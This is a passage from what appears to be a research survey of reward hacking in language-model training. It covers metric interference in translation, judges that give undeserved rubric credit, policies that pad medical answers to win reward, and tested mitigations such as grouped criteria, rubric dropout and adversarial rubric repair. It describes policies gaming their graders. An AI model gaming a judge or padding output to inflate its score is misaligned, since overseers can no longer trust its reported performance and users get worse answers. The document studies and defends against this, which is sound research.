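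To solve this, they alternated between training the two models. After each round, they trained the reward model to distinguish GPT-4o's translations from the policy's latest translations and some of its older ones. GPT-4o's average score for the policy rose from 3.13 before training to 3.26 after the first round and 3.68 after the second, but fell to 3.53 after the third. These scores may partly measure resemblance to GPT-4o, because it also wrote the translations the policy was trained to match.

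For news translation, they also trained the reward model to predict BLEU. Without this addition, the English–Chinese BLEU score fell from 33.3 to 30.1 over three rounds. With it, the score rose from 34.8 to 39.4. That rise is unsurprising because the reward included BLEU, but the final score on the reference-free metric COMETKiwi was also slightly higher with the addition (72.6 against 71.9). The gains did not extend to English–German, which was not part of the training and where the COMETKiwi score fell from 71.5 to 68.7.

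### When a metric grades what it has selected

A metric can become unreliable even without being used as a training reward. For example, a translation system can write 20 candidate translations and use a metric to pick one. If the same metric is then used to grade the system, the score will be too high. *Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) calls this metric interference, a term that also covers training on a metric or using it to choose training data.

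The reason is mostly statistical. Suppose a metric's score is a translation's true quality plus an error, and that both vary by about 1 point between candidates. The best score among 20 candidates will be about 2.6 points above average. On average, half of this comes from higher quality and half from a lucky error, so the translation is only 1.3 points better than average. A second metric with unrelated errors would correctly score it 1.3 points above average. If the second metric's errors had a correlation of 0.5 with the first's, it would score the translation about 2.0 points above average.

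Real metrics show a similar pattern. Pombal and colleagues had a model translate English into Chinese and selected from 20 candidates with COMET or with BLEURT, another learned metric. They compared the results with the model's ordinary output:

| Selected with | COMET | BLEURT | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 87.22 | 72.89 | 44.46 |
| COMET | 88.38 | 72.55 | 40.21 |
| BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 39.14 |

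Each metric gave the highest scores to the translations it had been used to select. A lead of more than one COMET point would ordinarily suggest that people would prefer the winner over 90% of the time, but that inference is unreliable once a metric has been used for selection. In the three other language pairs, COMET and BLEURT agreed, which would have looked like independent confirmation, but both were trained on similar data and so probably make similar mistakes. The same bias appeared when two language models were used as judges.

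Pombal and colleagues found that, for about a third of sentences, selection with COMET produced a new version that scored higher than the old one on COMET but lower on a metric based on shared characters. Comparing COMET with human ratings showed the same distortion. Selection can still improve translations, since earlier studies found that people usually prefer the selected ones, but the metric used to select them exaggerates the improvement.

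The paper's correction, MintAdjust, uses translations from unaffected systems to learn to predict COMET scores from other metrics' scores. It then replaces the affected system's COMET scores with these predictions. On WMT's 2024 test, this ranked systems and translations more accurately than leading metrics did in most language pairs. It still depends on having other metrics that the selection hasn't distorted much.

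### Automatic and human rankings at WMT

WMT's 2025 competition was a large natural test of this problem. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) averaged scores from three learned metrics and two language-model judges. They warned that the ranking might favour systems that had used metrics to select their outputs, and that some entrants had used one of the judging methods as a training reward.

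Shy-hunyuan-MT, a fairly small model, came first in all but one of the language pairs. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, report that it did considerably worse than the top systems when professional annotators marked errors and gave scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best system overall. The automatic scores already contained a hint of this:

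| Scorer | Egyptian Arabic: Shy-hunyuan-MT | Egyptian Arabic: Gemini | Czech: Shy-hunyuan-MT | Czech: Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetricX | −5.7 | −7.6 | −5.5 | −6.2 |
| xCOMET | 0.388 | 0.267 | 0.639 | 0.574 |
| COMETKiwi | 0.658 | 0.552 | 0.658 | 0.633 |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 75.0 | 84.5 | 89.4 | 91.5 |
| Command A as judge | 76.3 | 79.5 | 83.7 | 83.8 |
| Combined rank (1 is best) | 1.0 | 5.6 | 1.0 | 3.4 |

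All three learned metrics scored Shy-hunyuan-MT above Gemini, while both judges scored Gemini higher, though in one case by only 0.1 points. Averaging the scores didn't remove the bias because the three learned metrics shared it. The scores are consistent with metric interference but don't prove it, since the metrics might give higher scores to a system's style even if its developers never used them. Shy-hunyuan-MT was also a good system, and people ranked it best among those that met WMT's limits on size and training data. The automatic ranking helped decide which systems people would evaluate, and it remained the official result for the others.

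In 2026, WMT again relied on people to evaluate systems, using a method it describes as contrastive (WMT, 2026). One automatic grader's results show why people are still necessary. In *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026), machine translations that people had corrected had the best average rank, 1.3, while translations that people wrote from scratch averaged 13.3. The corrected translations may have been more polished, or the grader may give higher scores to wording that began as machine output. Its developers left the question to the human evaluation. The second explanation is plausible, because Ferstler's readers tended to prefer human translations of novels that every metric had scored below the machine translations.

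### Tasks without a source text

Liu and colleagues could measure padding and omissions because a translation should normally cover its whole source and add nothing. Few other open-ended tasks have such a clear standard. A summary has a source but should leave most of it out, so their alignment score would penalize good summaries. Medical advice has no source text to cover, and catching an invented detail in it may take research, whereas anyone who reads Chinese can catch an invented subtitle by looking at the original.

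The language check is easier to adapt. Before scoring, designers can use simple software to reject outputs that a judge has rarely seen, such as empty answers or copies of the question. The trick of writing a translation twice could also work in other tasks. If a judge reads an answer and a model answer in one block of text, the policy could add text that looks like the model answer. Designers should clearly mark where the policy's output begins and ends, and remove any imitation of those marks.

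Updating the judge during training can work for other tasks too, if a better model or a person supplies examples of good answers. An independent check on the result is harder to find. BLEU is a poor measure of translation quality, but because its errors differ from those of learned metrics, it exposed problems they missed. However, it needs reference translations, and it works tolerably only because good translations of the same sentence share many words. Two good answers to a request for advice may share very few, and a second language model may miss the same problems as the first. For such tasks, people may have to read a sample of the outputs throughout training.

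## Where rubric rewards leave gaps

Medical advice has no source text to check it against, so designers often use a rubric to list what a good answer should contain. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had language models write a rubric from a reference answer for each of about 40,000 medical and science questions.

The rubrics had an average of 7.5 criteria. The models labelled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall, and Gunjal and colleagues gave these labels weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. A pitfall is a mistake, and an answer earns the points by avoiding it. The training reward is

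r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ,

where wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if the judge decides that the answer meets it and 0 if not. Dividing by the total weight keeps every reward between 0 and 1, so a question with a long rubric doesn't count for more than one with a short rubric.

Suppose a British patient writes, "I took two paracetamol an hour ago and my head still hurts. Can I take two more?" A model replies, "Not yet. Leave at least four hours between doses, and take no more than eight 500 mg tablets in 24 hours." An invented rubric might score the reply like this:

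| Criterion | Label | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says to leave at least four hours between doses | Essential | 1.0 | Yes |
| Gives the limit of eight 500 mg tablets in 24 hours | Essential | 1.0 | Yes |
| Warns that cold remedies may also contain paracetamol | Important | 0.7 | No |
| Suggests resting or drinking water | Optional | 0.3 | No |
| Does not recommend exceeding the limit | Pitfall | 0.9 | Yes |

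The reward is 2.9 / 3.9, or about 0.74. Two more sentences would raise it to 1. Another three pages after that would leave it at 1, because no criterion covers length. (A reply that left out the four-hour gap but included both missing items would also earn 0.74. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) blames this kind of compensation for medical models that meet more criteria but give worse advice.)

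Gunjal and colleagues tested their trained models on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with physician-written criteria. The best model scored up to 31% higher than one trained on a judge's overall mark without a rubric. In training the best model, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single mark from 1 to 10 instead of using the formula above. Rubrics written for each question also worked better than one generic list. But GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and testing, so any mistakes it tends to make could have raised the scores in both.

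### A weak judge and a strong judge

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, looked for such mistakes. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 12,519 medical questions and, separately, on 19,806 science questions. They trained on each set twice, once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with GPT-OSS-120B, which costs much more to run. The reference panel was GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

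On answers from the untrained model, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of criteria in both medicine and science. GPT-4o-mini agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science, and most of its errors gave credit that the panel would have refused. In medicine, such errors made up 10% of its judgements. Because the untrained model met fewer than 30% of the criteria, roughly a third of the credits GPT-4o-mini gave were undeserved before training began.

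To see what training added, Mahmoud and colleagues checked the policy every 25 steps. They took the criteria that the training judge had started to credit since the previous check, and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected:

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

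With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, most of the medical policy's apparent improvement late in training was therefore not in its answers. The share rose by about as much in versions of the model with 14 and 32 billion parameters, which are still small by current standards. Mahmoud and colleagues trained only one model for each set-up, so they could not measure how much results vary by chance.

The panel's score for the medical policy rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450, while the training judge's score kept rising almost to the end. Part of the increase in the undeserved share of new credits, from 39% to 65%, may therefore reflect real gains running out. HealthBench scores also peaked, at step 200, and then lost a quarter of their gain. This is reward hacking in the everyday sense, which includes stagnation, but not by the stricter definition of Laidlaw and colleagues,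 because the policy still finished above its starting point.

The panel makes mistakes too. Mahmoud and colleagues compared it with medical and science experts on about 3,200 judgements in each field. The panel members' F1 scores, averaged over met and unmet criteria, were between 79 and 81, and GPT-OSS-120B, the strong judge, scored 80. The strong judge therefore agreed with the experts about as well as the panel checking it did, so some of the credits the panel rejected in those runs may have been deserved. GPT-4o-mini scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science.

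Asking three frontier models about every criterion is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also devised a warning sign that needs no panel. It relies on the fact that a model writes much better answers, by the rubric's standard, when it can see the rubric. The untrained medical model scored 0.75 with the rubric in its instructions and 0.25 without. They sampled answers that the policy wrote with the rubric in view and calculated

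Δ = (average log-probability per token without the rubric) − (the same with the rubric).

As Δ rises towards zero, the policy's ordinary answers become more like the ones it writes when given the rubric. Within each training run, Δ had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's score, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. A designer could use Δ to decide when to stop training, but not to detect a bad rubric, because Δ is measured against answers written to that rubric, as if they were ideal.

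### Three kinds of undeserved credit

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 undeserved credits from the four main runs. GPT-5.4 described the reason for each in a sentence, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into three types. The examples here are invented for the paracetamol question:

| Type of mistake | Share | Criterion | Answer that wrongly gets credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a criterion | 36% | Says to wait four hours and explains why | "Wait four hours before taking more." |
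| Treating something implied as stated | 35% | Gives the limit of eight tablets in 24 hours | "Follow the dose on the packet." |
| Accepting something related | 29% | Warns that an overdose can damage the liver | "Too much can upset your stomach." |

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same. They also stayed similar across both fields and throughout training. This suggests that the mistakes come more from the difficulty of checking criteria than from the quirks of one model, though the exact proportions depend on how another model sorted the mistakes.

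*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) describes a real case in which a patient asked how often to have check-ups after receiving a stent, and whether the schedule varied by region. One criterion required the model to ask where the patient lived. The model said that guidelines differ between regions but gave no schedule and asked no questions, yet the judge marked the criterion as met.

They then tested how much a judge's credit depends on the required content. They took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion during training and used GPT-5.5 to delete everything that could satisfy that criterion. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 70%. When GPT-5.5 deleted only generic remarks, GPT-4o-mini kept 93% of the credits and GPT-5.4-mini kept 95%. The newer judge's credit depended more on the required content, but still far too little. Some of the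 original credits may have been undeserved, in which case GPT-5.5 had little to delete.

A policy can learn to exploit such a judge without any information about how the judge works. If the average reward in a GRPO group is 0.60, training should make an evasive answer that deserves 0.55 less likely. One undeserved credit might raise its reward to 0.70, and training would then make it more likely.

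### Better by the rubric, worse without it

Even a judge that never made these mistakes could reward a bad answer if the rubric left something out. To look for omissions, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the original medical model with the one trained under the strong judge. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, the same three models preferred the original on 78.4%. They also rated both models' answers from 1 to 7:

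| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The average answer had grown from 2,086 characters to 5,778. In science, where answers grew less, the model trained under the strong judge still won only 37.6% of comparisons made without the rubric. In both fields, the overall rating fell at least twice as far after training with the weak judge as with the strong one, so a stronger judge reduced the fall but did not prevent it.

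However, the comparison without the rubric was not neutral, because the panel was instructed to count false claims and to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. Answers scored 7 for correctness if they had no errors, 5 if they had one or two, and 1 if they had five or more. A model that triples its number of claims at the same error rate will do badly on this scale.

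That seems close to what happened. When training led the policy to meet more of the criteria that call for specific content, its answers also contained more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more false claims (0.20), but the share of claims that were false stayed about the same (−0.01). Patients may well care more about the number of false claims than the proportion, since each one could mislead them. But nobody asked patients or doctors which answers they preferred, and a panel with different instructions might have rated the trained model higher.

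The effect was also weaker on HealthBench questions, where the trained model's answers were 1.7 times as long as the original model's and its overall rating fell only from 4.64 to 4.41. Its HealthBench score rose from 0.21 to 0.31 over the same training, so a rubric written by physicians also rewarded answers that the panel liked slightly less.

Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, repeated the medical experiment with a newer judge and got a more extreme result. Training raised the model's coverage of the rubric from 22.6% to 35.7%, but it also raised the average length of its answers from 2,432 characters to 9,195. Given the same instructions as before, GPT-5.4 preferred the trained model to the original on 3.1% of prompts. Ryu and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 check the answers almost sentence by sentence, and found that the share of sentences that were both necessary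 and correct fell from 46.6% to 25.5%. If sentences stayed about the same length, the amount of useful text doubled, and the amount of useless or false text grew more than fivefold.

Ryu and colleagues describe the standard rubric reward as measuring recall (the share of the wanted content that an output includes) but not precision (the share of the output's content that is wanted). The word-alignment score that helped stop translation models from padding their output measured both.

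Padding can occur without a weighted sum. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a model with judges that read the rubric and gave one overall rating. The share of answers that reached a limit of about 4,000 characters rose from 4% before training to between 16% (with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the judge) and 97% (with GPT-OSS-120B). GPT-OSS-120B was the strong judge in the earlier study, so a judge that is good at checking criteria can evidently still encourage very long answers.

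### What rubrics ask for

A presence criterion rewards an answer for containing something, and an absence criterion rewards it for being free of a fault. Mahmoud and colleagues had a model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 medical prompts. They then compared how often the original model and the one trained under the strong judge met each kind:

| What the criterion asks for | Share of weight | Original model | Trained model |
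|---|---|---|---|
| A specific statement | 49.4% | 21% | 34% |
| A list of items | 17.9% | 28% | 46% |
| A style, such as plain language | 11.3% | 54% | 60% |
| A safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 26% | 60% |
| Mention of a topic | 3.3% | 35% | 58% |
| **All presence criteria** | **90.2%** | **28%** | **43%** |
| No incorrect statements | 3.6% | 36% | 39% |
| No forbidden content | 5.0% | 59% | 53% |
| **All absence criteria** | **8.6%** | **52%** | **50%** |

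(The remaining 1% of the weight fitted neither group.) Safety disclaimers improved most, and they are among the easiest things to add, since one stock sentence about seeing a doctor is often enough. The panel's safety rating still fell slightly.

The imbalance arises because someone who writes a rubric from a good reference answer can list the facts it contains, but the answer doesn't show the many ways in which another answer could be wrong, misleading or dull. Pitfalls made up only 13% of the medical criteria and 14.5% of the science criteria that Gunjal and colleagues used, and these figures overstate the share of absence criteria. In one of their published examples, about treating a patient whose blood is too acidic, the only pitfall is failing to mention the risks of correcting the acidity too quickly, which an answer avoids by including another fact.

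When Gunjal and colleagues removed the pitfalls from a set of rubrics, the trained model's HealthBench score stayed at 37.2%. They suggest this is because language models are bad at anticipating other models' mistakes. HealthBench may also be part of the reason. By Mahmoud's count, presence criteria carry 76% of its weight, so a model could pad its answers considerably without losing many points.

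Mahmoud and colleagues describe their evidence linking the 90% share to the padding as correlational. They did not train a model on more balanced rubrics to see whether its answers stayed short. Ryu and colleagues came closer to a test by having a model increase the weights of the existing absence criteria. The answers still averaged 9,106 characters, and the trained model won 8.5% of comparisons instead of 3.1%. The share of weight therefore can't be the whole explanation. The content of the existing absence criteria probably mattered more than their weight, since a criterion against inventing eligibility rules, one of Mahmoud's examples, won't discourage padding however much weight it has.

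### Why training exploits an omission

A policy could in principle leave the unscored qualities of its answers alone while improving the scored ones. It tends not to when both compete for something limited, such as space. Suppose every answer must be exactly 200 words long. The policy spends x words on content that the rubric scores and the other 200 − x on things it doesn't, such as checking that it has understood the question. Both kinds of content matter equally to the reader, and each has diminishing returns, so that

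quality = √x + √(200 − x), but reward = √x.

| Words on scored content | Words on other things | Reward | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 150 | 7.1 | 19.3 |
| 100 | 100 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| 150 | 50 | 12.2 | 19.3 |
| 200 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

A policy whose answers start at 50 words gets better until they reach 100. The reward then keeps rising while quality falls, and by the end the answers are much worse than before training. A designer who checked quality only early in training would think the reward was working well.

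Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved an early general version of this result in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021). In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, the score covers only some of them, and limited resources force trade-offs between them. If optimization settles in a final state, every attribute missing from the score is at its lowest possible value. If a missing attribute were above its minimum, the optimizer could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to increase a scored attribute. This would raise the score, so the state would not be final.

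The lowest possible value isn't always terrible, so a second theorem gives the conditions for real harm. Any large enough change to the world, in any direction, must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one missing attribute must be able to fall far enough. The person then ends up worse off than at any chosen level, including the starting point. This outcome is no longer guaranteed if the optimizer can't affect the missing attributes, or if the designer can keep revising the score.

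Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a website that recommends content. Its owner cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, variety and the well-being of the community, but scores only the first two because the others are harder to measure. As the website optimizes that score, total value to the owner rises at first and then falls. This happens whichever two attributes the score includes, so picking better ones delays the harm but doesn't prevent it.

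Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply a similar argument to AI training and trace it to the economists Holmström and Milgrom, who showed in 1991 that workers shift their effort towards tasks that are easier to measure. Wang and Huang call this distortion inevitable, but their proof compares the trained system with an ideal one, and a system can fall short of the ideal and still be better than it was before training. They also accept that the distortion is weaker when scored and unscored qualities improve together. In the 200-word example, a clear statement of the dose limit might also make the rest of the answer easier to follow.

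Real answers don't have a fixed length, and the medical policies mostly met more criteria by writing more. Conciseness was itself a missing attribute, and training reduced it in exchange for coverage. Mahmoud and colleagues capped answers at 2,000 tokens during training, which limited how far conciseness could fall, so the second theorem doesn't guarantee a disaster here. But readers will only read so much, and a patient with a headache who gives up halfway through 5,778 characters may never reach the warning about cold remedies.

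### Timid answers and padded answers

An error count such as MQM has the opposite weakness, because the safest output is one that attempts little, like the safe version of the wolf's couplet. Here is how the two designs would treat three answers to the patient with the headache:

| Answer | Errors found | Rubric reward |
|---|---|---|
| Timid: "Please ask a pharmacist." | None | 0.23 |
| Focused: gives the four-hour gap, the daily limit and the warning about cold remedies | None | 0.92 |
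| Padded: meets all five criteria over three pages, and says wrongly that ibuprofen contains paracetamol | One major | 1.00 |

The error count gives the timid and focused answers the same score, and the rubric scores the padded answer above both. Most patients would want the focused answer, but neither design puts it alone at the top. The timid answer gets its 0.23 for not recommending an overdose, a criterion that a blank page would also meet. Adding absence criteria to a rubric therefore partly reproduces the error count's leniency toward answers that say little.

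## Changes to rubrics that have been tested against gaming

Neither an error count nor a rubric ranked the focused answer to the headache question above all the others. Researchers have tried to fix rubrics by changing how the criteria combine, which ones count at each training step, and what they require.

### Stopping easy points from replacing a vital one

Suppose another patient writes, "I've had toothache all day and taken twelve 500 mg paracetamol tablets. I feel fine. Do I need to do anything?" Twelve is four more than the daily limit, and an overdose can damage the liver before the person feels ill, so the patient should get urgent medical advice. An invented rubric might look like this:

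| Criterion | Group | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the patient to get urgent medical advice | Urgency | 2 |
| Explains that feeling fine doesn't rule out liver damage | Urgency | 1 |
| Says to take no more paracetamol for now | Urgency | 1 |
| Gives the limit of eight tablets in 24 hours | Prevention | 1 |
| Warns that cold remedies may also contain paracetamol | Prevention | 1 |
| Recommends seeing a dentist | Toothache | 1 |

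An urgent answer meets the three urgency criteria and no others. A padded answer meets everything except the advice to get help. A bare answer is just "Call 111 now", which is the number for urgent medical advice in England. Their rewards depend on how the criteria combine:

| Answer | Weighted sum | Grouped criteria | Automatic failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Padded | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0 |
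| Bare | 0.29 | 0 | 0.29 |

A patient who followed the padded answer would stay at home, but the weighted sum still ranks it first because its five easy points outweigh the missing advice.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes grouping related criteria, so that a group earns its weight only if the answer meets all of them:

R = Σ Wₖ Πcᵢ / Σ Wₖ,

where Wₖ is the total weight of group k, and cᵢ is 1 for each criterion in the group that the answer meets and 0 for each one it misses. A model forms two to five groups for each question before training. It also gives each group a failure clause, such as delaying urgent care, and an answer that triggers the clause loses that group's points.

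Grouping also changes how much the reward rises when the policy learns to meet one more criterion. Under the weighted sum, learning to include "take no more paracetamol" always adds 1/7 to the reward. With grouping, it adds 4/7 multiplied by the probability that the answer meets the other two urgency criteria. If the policy meets each of those 90% of the time, independently, the gain is 0.46, but if it meets each only 20% of the time, the gain is 0.02.

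MQM's automatic failure gives the padded answer no points and lets the bare answer keep its points. Grouping still gives the padded answer points for prevention and toothache, and ranks it above the bare answer. Automatic failure gives the better order for this patient, but it works only if someone has identified the critical criterion.

To test grouping, the researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on medical questions. They measured coverage with HealthBench's criteria for each question, and appropriateness with separate criteria that physicians had written, such as whether an emergency referral is clear. Training used neither set. The results, averaged over three runs for each trained model, were:

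| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 | 11,700 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria count triple | 32.0 | 25.3 | 12,400 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 | 6,800 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 33.8 | 34.9 | 10,400 |
| Same criteria, one overall mark | 34.9 | 36.7 | 10,700 |
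| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 35.0 | 36.8 | 9,800 |

Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. Heavier weights and shorter answers recovered almost none, so length alone doesn't explain the loss. But a single overall mark did as well as the full method. These results are good evidence against adding up separately judged criteria in medicine, and weaker evidence that grouping is the best alternative.

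Edits to the untrained model's answers help explain the result. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the weighted sum by 7.3 points out of 100, while deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9. Under the full method, the first edit raised the score by 2.2 points and the second lowered it by 2.2.

The policy can still raise its score by padding, because the groups' points are added together. Asked about a baby with a fever, the model trained on the weighted sum wrote 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. The model trained with groups met both but still wrote 5,300 characters. Across all questions, its appropriateness remained far below the untrained model's. In blind comparisons without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the untrained model in 33% of the pairs with a clear winner, and GPT-5.6-luna chose it in 80%.

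A simpler method, training the model to imitate good answers without reinforcement learning, did better on appropriateness. It raised the appropriateness score to 66.3, with about the same coverage as the full method. Each of those answers was the best of six under a rubric, so rubrics may do less harm when they select examples than when they supply the reward. However, imitation lowered the model's score on a science exam by 5 points.

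### Hiding some criteria at each step

A policy can also exploit a rubric because its criteria are the same at every step. *Rubric Dropout* removes a random 30–50% of them from the reward at each step, always leaving at least three. It scores all 16 answers sampled for a question on the same remaining criteria, so their rewards are comparable.

Suppose two answers each lead their group by 4 points, one through a single criterion worth 4 and the other through four criteria worth 1 each. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being hidden, both lead by 2 points on average. But the first answer's lead is always either 0 or 4, which gives a standard deviation of 2, while the second's has a standard deviation of 1. Dropout therefore gives a noisier signal for answers that depend on one trick. The researchers offer this as intuition, not an established explanation.

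They trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 score the policy on separate questions every 20 steps. Claude's scores were:

| Criteria hidden | Medicine: best | Medicine: steps 400–600 | Science: best | Science: steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

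Dropout slowed the decline but did not prevent it. In science, training without dropout and stopping at the best point would have given a much better model than continuing to train with dropout. Finding that point takes a stronger judge, which cost 20 times as much per token but only had to score occasional samples.

Some of the smaller gains may be due to chance, since nearly every result comes from one training run. With a 4-billion-parameter model in medicine, hiding half the criteria raised the late score from 23.2 to 26.2, but a second run with the same settings scored 23.1, which is no gain. The seven-point gain in science is less likely to be due to chance.

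Near-duplicate criteria weaken dropout. In a rubric about a common elbow injury in toddlers, one criterion asks for an explanation that mentions loose ligaments, and another requires the exact phrase "ligament laxity". If each has a 50% chance of being hidden, both are hidden only 25% of the time. Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and hides them together, so both are hidden 50% of the time. It scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout across three model sizes and both fields. But the 2.8-point gain came from the 4-billion-parameter medical model, and in an earlier pair of runs with that model, ordinary dropout scored higher (26.2 against 25.1).

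Dropout can't add a criterion that the rubric lacks, so if nothing in the full rubric penalizes padding, nothing in a random half of it will either. Dropout can also hide the most important criterion. Whenever "get urgent medical advice" is hidden, the padded answer to the patient with toothache earns full marks. The researchers mention that designers could exempt such criteria from dropout, but did not test this.

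### Revising criteria during training

Another approach is to change the rubric in response to what the policy writes. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) had a model compare the policy's answers with those of an earlier version of the policy. The model listed differences that the rubric didn't cover and turned them into new criteria. Eight pairs of answers to a question typically produced about eight new criteria, which counted alongside the originals.

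One of their examples is a question about testing for carbon dioxide, where the only criterion is that the answer must mention that limewater turns milky. An answer that also includes an irrelevant fact about solubility still gets full marks, and one that usefully adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide gets no extra credit. Comparing the two answers could reveal both gaps.

Rezaei and colleagues also prove an upper limit on how much missing criteria can distort a training update. The limit is proportional to the total weight of those criteria, so adding them to the rubric lowers it. The proof assumes that the judge applies the existing criteria correctly, so it doesn't cover cases where the judge gives undeserved credit.

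Their method improved results by up to 8% over fixed rubrics, on held-out human-written rubrics and public benchmarks. However, comparing two answers doesn't reveal a fault they share. If answers get slightly longer at each step, comparing the policy with its previous version may never reveal the padding. Comparing it with the original model should, though in their tests comparing it with the previous version worked about as well. *DR Tulu* (2025) also uses evolving rubrics, to train a research assistant that searches the web and must support its claims with what it finds.

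MetaRubric, Fan and Yoon's method, revises the wording of criteria but keeps their requirements. For example, "considers the patient's location" might become "asks for the patient's location", so a remark about regional differences no longer earns credit. A revision takes effect only if it makes the judge agree more with a reference panel on held-out answers and a separate review finds that the requirement hasn't changed. The method also gives more weight to the kinds of criteria the policy often fails, and checks that the answer contains and supports whatever earns credit.

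With Qwen3-4B, MetaRubric raised the accuracy score on difficult HealthBench questions from 10.6 under ordinary training to 13.0. Another training algorithm, Dr. GRPO, reached 13.3 without changing the rubric. On PubMedQA, a test with known answers, MetaRubric scored 78.4%, compared with 72.4% for ordinary training and 76.6% for Dr. GRPO. Each result comes from one run, so the small differences between MetaRubric and Dr. GRPO may not be reliable.

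Fan and Yoon then trained a new policy on the final rubric alone. It scored only 9.0 on the HealthBench questions, worse than ordinary training on the original rubric, so the revised rubric was not simply a better one. They suggest that revisions help most when they address the mistakes the policy is making at the time. If so, a designer can't perfect a rubric in one training run and reuse it in the next.

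### Attacking a rubric before training

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, look for gaps before any policy can exploit them. Their procedure repeats these steps for up to seven rounds:

1. A model writes an answer that should meet every criterion but contains a serious fault.
2. A judge confirms that the answer gets full marks, and another confirms the fault.
3. A model revises the rubric to catch the fault.
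4. The revision stands if the faulty answer no longer gets full marks and a reviewing model approves.

For example, a rubric that checks only whether an answer names Paris as the capital of France would give full marks to an answer that also says Paris is in Asia. The repaired rubric also checks the extra claim.

Yang and colleagues measured how often rubrics scored the better of two answers higher. Rubrics that a model wrote directly from the question did so 70.1% of the time, compared with 77.1% for repaired rubrics. When a model described possible faults without writing a faulty answer, the figure was only 71.7%, so most of the benefit depended on having a concrete example. The repaired rubrics were hardly longer than the originals.

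They then trained three small models on 2,000 questions. Repaired rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, including every comparison that corrected for length or style. This is indirect evidence of less gaming, because they did not track whether the reward and a more trusted score diverged during training.

The repair can also stop too early, because a revision only has to make the faulty answer fail one criterion. With five equally weighted criteria, that answer could still earn 0.8 and beat a sound answer that misses two. The attacks test whether the rubric catches a fault, but not whether easy points on other criteria can outweigh it. An attacker that writes a few answers per question may also miss tricks that a policy would find over thousands of attempts.

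*Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that a reward's errors matter most among high-scoring outputs, because training moves the policy towards them. A rubric that separates bad translations from good ones may be useless once the policy produces only good ones. The paper proposes writing rubrics from examples of strong answers, so that the criteria can separate good from excellent.

In Yang and colleagues' tests, this method picked the better answer 74.0% of the time, more often than any other alternative to their own method. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B, this method gave a slightly higher raw win rate than the repaired rubrics (40.0% against 39.6%) but a lower one after a correction for length (31.9% against 33.6%), so longer answers may explain some of its success. Finer distinctions can also narrow the policy's output when the client would accept either of two versions, such as B and C of the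 leaflet line.

### Adding penalties

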